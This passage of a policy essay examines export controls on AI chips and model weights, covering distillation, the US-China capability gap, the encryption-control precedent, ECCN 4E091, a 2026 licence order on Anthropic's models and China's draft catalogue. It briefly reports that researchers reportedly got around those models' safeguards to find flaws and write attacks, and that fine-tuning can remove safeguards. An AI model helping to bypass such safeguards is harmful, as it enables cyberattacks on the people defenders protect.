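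Chip controls do not stop distillation, because the developer needs only a stronger model's answers and can get them over the internet. The stronger model's owner can block suspicious accounts, but has to tell them apart from ordinary customers who also ask many questions.

Distillation mostly helps developers catch up. A model can learn from its teacher only what the teacher can already do, so a developer that wants to take the lead must run its own experiments and training. It is unclear how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation, which makes the efficiency estimates harder to apply to them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, left out distilled models to get a cleaner measurement.

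### The capability gap in late 2026

The best Chinese models that anyone can download are now a few months behind the best closed models on general tests. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released about three and a half months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Epoch AI found that the gap on its own index averaged four months from January to May 2026.

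The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in its tests, six to seven months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured gap depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may overstate the abilities of models that are catching up.

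These gaps are smaller than the hardware deficit suggests. With a sevenfold deficit and the measured rate of efficiency gains, a Chinese developer should be about 13 months behind, or around nine if its compute also grows 2.5 times a year. Distillation could explain part of the difference, as could faster efficiency improvements or better access to chips than analysts think. A leading Chinese developer may also have a larger share of its country's chips than an American one. The data can't separate these explanations.

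The gap shrank while the rules became stricter, but Chinese companies were also smuggling and renting more chips in those years. Their models therefore show what developers could achieve under controls with large holes. The shrinking gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, nor does the remaining gap prove that they worked, because nobody knows how good the models from DeepSeek and Z.ai would be if both companies could buy any chip they wanted.

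Comparing open and closed models is also different from comparing China and the United States, because American companies have released open-weight models too, including Meta's Llama series. The leading laboratories keep stronger models to themselves, so the gap between released models may be smaller than the gap between the best models each side has.

Measuring a gap in months can hide how much ability is at stake. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a three-month gap now contains almost as much improvement as a six-month gap did earlier. None of these tests measures how many customers a company can serve or how many copies of a model it can run at once, which is where a lack of chips probably hurts the most.

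### Software and hardware in quantum computing

Better software lowers hardware needs in quantum computing too. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of RSA encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. By 2025 Gidney had lowered the estimate to under one million by improving the algorithm and the error correction, without assuming better qubits. That is at least a twentyfold reduction in six years, or a halving about every 17 months.

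But no quantum computer can yet break RSA, so the reduction doesn't let anyone do it with cheaper or unlisted hardware. Google's and China's best-known superconducting processors each have only enough physical qubits to store one reliable qubit in a distance-7 surface code, and breaking RSA would take more than a thousand reliable qubits. Even in the Hefei team's result of December 2026, operations on error-corrected qubits often failed. These machines would still be far too small with a code that needed half as many physical qubits, though such a code would be a major advance.

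AI developers could use their efficiency gains immediately. When Tencent found a way to train a good model on H20s, those chips were already on sale below the control threshold. Quantum computers that could break RSA are much further from the control thresholds. The American entry covers every computer with at least 2,000 qubits, whatever its error rate, so Gidney's 2025 estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA would have to fall another 500-fold before such a machine might escape the control.

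Distillation has no real counterpart in quantum computing either. A laboratory could rent time on a foreign quantum computer and collect millions of results, but those results would not improve its own machine, because the laboratory would still have to build the qubits.

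## Can trained models be put on a control list?

Governments can put trained models on a control list, and both the United States and China have tried. Such a control can work while a few companies keep the weights on their own secure servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and governments can't get them back by requiring a licence.

A trained model is a file of numbers, so among the items of 2019 it most resembles an encryption algorithm, not a quantum computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to People's Daily Online. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about three hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

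### Where encryption controls ended up

Until 1996 the United States treated most strong encryption software as a weapon. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people in other countries could buy and scan. American software companies complained that foreign competitors were selling encryption that they themselves could not export.

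In January 2000 the US government largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreign buyers. Companies now mostly have to classify their products, file some reports and avoid exporting to embargoed countries. Published source code can be exported almost anywhere, though anyone who publishes non-standard encryption still has to notify the government. When BIS added post-quantum algorithms in 2019, it placed them under the same lenient rules.

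Model weights are just as easy to copy, and developers publish many of them. Downloads of Chinese open-weight models have passed 10 billion, according to the People's Daily article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), which cites China's industry ministry.

Model weights should be easier to control than encryption as long as nobody has published them. A good programmer can write an encryption program from a description in a journal, but someone who knows how a company trained its model still needs a great deal of computing power to produce similar weights. The owners also have less reason to oppose controls. Encryption companies wanted to sell their software abroad, whereas the developers of the strongest closed models sell access and keep the weights.

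Models also need much better hardware than encryption, which runs on any phone. Controls on computing power can stop someone from training a model like Kimi K3, but not from running a copy. The model would fit in the memory of one or two servers with eight B200 chips each. Sixteen B200s have a combined TPP of about 580,000, less than 5 percent of the amount that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

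### Software for satellite images

The first American control aimed specifically at modern AI software covered a tool for training models. On 6 January 2020 BIS began to require a licence for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photos, and point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps made of measured points. The requirement applied to every destination except Canada. A program fell under the control only if it did all of the following:

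- it had a graphical interface in which the user could mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
- it adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and orientation;
- it trained a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network often used for images, to detect the object;
- it used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

A program that lacked any one of these features was outside the control. A programmer could have avoided it by replacing the graphical interface with written commands. The narrow wording spared most AI researchers from applying for licences, but it made the control easy to design around. The control included no measure of how well the software worked.

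BIS put the software in a temporary category called 0Y521, where an item can stay for a year. BIS can extend the control twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the item to a multilateral regime. It did so in 2021 and 2022, but Wassenaar members do not appear to have adopted the control. They would have had difficulty agreeing on it quickly, because the pandemic stopped them from holding their 2020 plenary.

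The entry is a weak precedent for controlling trained models. It described a commercial program by what its buttons and functions did. Officials can't describe a large language model that way, because the same weights can translate a letter or look for a flaw in a web browser.

### Closed weights and ECCN 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 instead defined models by their training compute. Its new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The E stands for technology, so BIS treated the weights as know-how rather than software.

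Companies would have needed a licence to export such weights, and officials would have applied a presumption of denial for most destinations. Companies based in the United States and certain partner countries could have used an exception if they met security conditions for storing the weights. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had produced with advanced American chips.

BIS exempted all open-weight models. It also wanted to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer existing closed models each time someone released a stronger open-weight model. Open-weight models are now only a few months behind closed ones on general tests, so the control would mainly protect the last few months of progress.

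It also created a strange incentive to publish weights. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single well-guarded data centre in India, but not to post them on a public website. Few companies would give away their best product to avoid applying for a licence, but a developer that was undecided about publishing would have found it legally easier to publish, even though publishing can't be reversed.

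Morrison Foerster reports that BIS never enforced 4E091, the entry for model weights, and formally removed it on 19 November 2026. Nobody ever had to comply with it, so we can't tell from it whether a control on weights would work.

### The order against Anthropic's models

Officials briefly restricted two leading models in 2026 by a different route, a letter to their developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models. This included releasing them to a foreign person anywhere in the world, even one of Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, describes press reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could then have used the models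 to find unknown security flaws and write working attacks.

The letter relied partly on the power to impose interim controls under Section 1758. It also cited a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown call it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement that applies to every foreign person.

The department went further than in 4E091 by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. This contradicted BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS did not already have that power.

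Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. By 6 July the department had withdrawn the order, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government.

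So the government can stop access to a model within hours if one company runs it and obeys the order. It could not have done the same with an open-weight model, which has no central service to switch off. The order also cut off American customers, whom export controls are not supposed to affect. To avoid that, a provider would have to know every user's nationality before an order arrived.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The case depends partly on how the law classifies a model. The letter didn't identify any item that Mythos and Fable were necessary to develop, produce or use, as the legal definition of technology requires. Now that the department has withdrawn the order, a court is less likely to settle the question.

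### China's Announcement No. 48

China is trying to control models as well. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部 2026) and its science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

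The draft would restrict the weights of any model that meets at least one of three tests. Two are thresholds of 10^26 training operations and 2 trillion parameters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that the third is a model's rank against others.

According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a complete ban would cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or central government work. It would also cover AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence instead. That distinction will be hard to apply, because a model that finds a vulnerability can often write the attack too.

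A ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua, the state news agency, how the draft would treat different ways of bringing a restricted model to foreign users:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | no licence |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | no licence |
| Publishes the model's weights | automatic licence |
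| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | ordinary licence |

Technology already made public, for example in an open-source release or a scientific paper, would be exempt. The spokesperson said the automatic licences would be granted almost immediately. This approach is much milder than an idea the ministry discussed in July with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a report that officials were then considering limits on foreign users' downloads of model weights.

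Like 4E091, the Chinese draft restricts a private transfer to a foreign company more tightly than a public release. This is a poor way to keep the weights from foreigners. It makes more sense if the government wants Chinese models to spread but also wants to know about commercial deals and be able to stop sales of technology that isn't public. According to CCTV News, the ministry promised to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced.

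### A duty to register already applies

Since 16 October, the ministry has required companies to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, including exports that had begun but were not yet complete. Companies must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

A company must register if it sells a technology abroad or licenses it for use there, or if a foreign buyer takes over the technology's owner. The takeover rule would cover the purchase of a Chinese AI company even if no file left the country.

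DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 23 October. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) that MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and upcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the registrations as state approval. The announcement itself requires only registration and gives no grounds for refusing it, though a Chinese company would probably not go ahead with a release if officials objected.

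The duty has not stopped large open releases. By 21 November Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily describes as the open model with the most parameters in the world. The model must therefore be well above the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters. The Chinese system so far resembles the one for encryption, in that companies report to the government and get easy terms for anything they make public.

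### What a threshold can measure

Neither training compute nor the number of parameters measures what a model can do, and they can give opposite answers. A common approximation is:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × units of training text

The active parameters are those that work on each unit of text, or token, which is a word or part of one. In a mixture of experts they can be a small fraction of the total. The following models are invented, but their sizes are plausible:

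| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.5 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training operations | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Above 2 trillion parameters? | Yes | No |
| Above 10^26 operations? | No | Yes |

Model B took ten times as much compute to train and may well be more capable, but it has less than half as many parameters. The Chinese draft would restrict both models, since a model has to meet only one of its tests. 4E091 would have covered only Model B, and only if its owner kept its weights unpublished.

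Officials can also verify a model's parameter count more easily than its training compute. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, but the file doesn't record how many operations were used in training. To determine that number, officials need the developer's logs or an estimate based on its hardware. A developer can report a figure slightly below 10^26 operations, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

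A developer can also stay below the threshold honestly, by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters or distilling a larger model into a smaller one. Since developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2026 should be considerably better than one trained with just over that in 2025.

A criterion based on rank would keep up with such progress without new rules. But nobody knows a model's rank until someone has tested it, and the results depend on the choice of tests. The ranking can also change after a release. A company might legally export the weights of the fifth-best model and find a month later that an improved test ranks it first.

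The best test would measure the dangerous ability directly, for example whether a model can break into a well-defended network. The Commerce Department seems to have been worried about this ability in its letter to Anthropic, but it named two products and gave other developers no threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for all developers under the temporary 0Y521 category, which it used for the satellite software. BIS would have to test models in secret before release and update the criteria as people learned to get better performance from the same weights.

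### Theft and leaks

An export control on model weights protects against theft only if it makes the owner guard them better, because thieves don't apply for licences. This is why the security conditions in 4E091 mattered more than its paperwork.

Meta's first Llama model shows what can happen without such protection. In February 2023 the company offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to them on an internet forum, and anybody could download them. A licensing officer might have approved every recipient, but a single recipient was enough to leak the file.

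Because the file is so large, limiting a server's outgoing data can slow a theft. A server needs little bandwidth to send text answers to customers, but copying 1.4 terabytes over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second takes 13 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits on outgoing data for this reason. The limits don't help against an employee who carries out a drive, so companies also restrict who can reach the weights and require more than one person to approve access.

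Such security measures become harder to maintain as weights are copied to more places. A company with customers worldwide wants copies on several continents, some of them in data centres that other companies own. Export law can make good security a condition of each transfer abroad. It can't require security for a leading model whose weights never leave the United States, but other laws could.

### Changing a model after release

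Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, often to adapt it to a language or a task. It takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute. For example, developers in Singapore built the multilingual model Sea-Lion v4 on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to People's Daily.

This causes trouble for any threshold based on training compute. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. If officials count the total, the second company has crossed a limit of 10^26 after doing less than a fifth of the training. If they count only the added operations, several companies could take turns and produce a very large model without any of them reaching the limit.

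People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards or make it better at a dangerous task, so a model that seemed harmless when its developer classified it can become more dangerous later. A developer that keeps the weights closed can refuse to let customers make such changes, but one that releases the weights cannot prevent the changes and will not know about them.

### Access without the weights

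Most people who want to use a model don't need its weights, because they can send it questions over the internet. 4E091 would not have restricted this access, and the Chinese draft wouldn't either. A control that covers only the weights therefore leaves open the easiest way for a criminal to use a model to write malicious code.

Leaving access open still has advantages, because the provider can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, none of which is possible after it hands over the weights. When somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the provider can also fix the problem for all users at once. A government might reasonably control the weights strictly and let the provider manage access, as long as the provider's safeguards work.

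The reports that led to the Anthropic order suggest that they don't always work. Limiting the most dangerous functions to customers whose identity the provider has checked would be more practical than banning all foreign users. The 26 June exemption for trusted partners was a rough version of this rule. But a trusted customer could still use the model's answers for distillation.

### How a court might treat published weights

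Weights that anyone can download from a public site count as published, so American export controls don't cover them. BIS could write an exception to this rule for certain models, as it did for some encryption software. People would still have the copies they had already downloaded, but the exception could stop a company from publishing its next model.

A company or researcher would then probably argue that the rule violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have considered this argument against export controls on encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that requiring a licence first was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new one because the government had relaxed the rules.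 In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

Those decisions don't settle the question for weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read trillions of numbers and learn what the developer was thinking. A judge might regard weights as a machine part stored in a file. But researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and share their own modified versions.

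Even if a court treated publishing weights as speech, it could still uphold a control. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a model that writes working cyberattacks, and could cite a stronger public interest than protecting film companies' copyrights. A ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be harder to defend, because most uses of those models are harmless.

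A licence requirement is much safer legally for closed weights than for published ones, because a company that sends a secret file to a paying customer isn't trying to publish anything. This is another reason for the exemption for published weights in 4E091, besides the practical one that they are hard to control.

### Controlling weights while few companies have them

The case for controlling weights is strongest for the newest closed models. Only a handful of companies have the weights of these models, and all have commercial reasons to keep them secret. Officials could visit all of these companies, but not the many thousands that write encryption software. Nobody else can make an equivalent model without many chips, so controls on chips and weights support each other. A rival that can steal the finished weights has less need for the chips required to train them.

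Controlling any single model could be useful even if the control did not last long. When a new model can find security flaws that older ones miss, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain browsers, power grids and hospitals. They can then repair some of the flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Open-weight models are still some months behind in cybersecurity, so defenders get a short head start. That is much more than encryption controls could offer by the late 1990s, when foreign companies already sold equivalent products.

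The argument depends on the strongest models staying closed. If a leading developer publishes its best weights, or a foreign developer catches up and publishes its own, the control protects nothing at that level. The United States can't prevent this alone, because Moonshot and DeepSeek decide under Chinese law what to publish, and the Chinese draft makes publication easy. The United States and China would both have to treat some abilities as too dangerous for open release. Both have already singled out AI that can write cyberattacks, so that would be the natural place to start.
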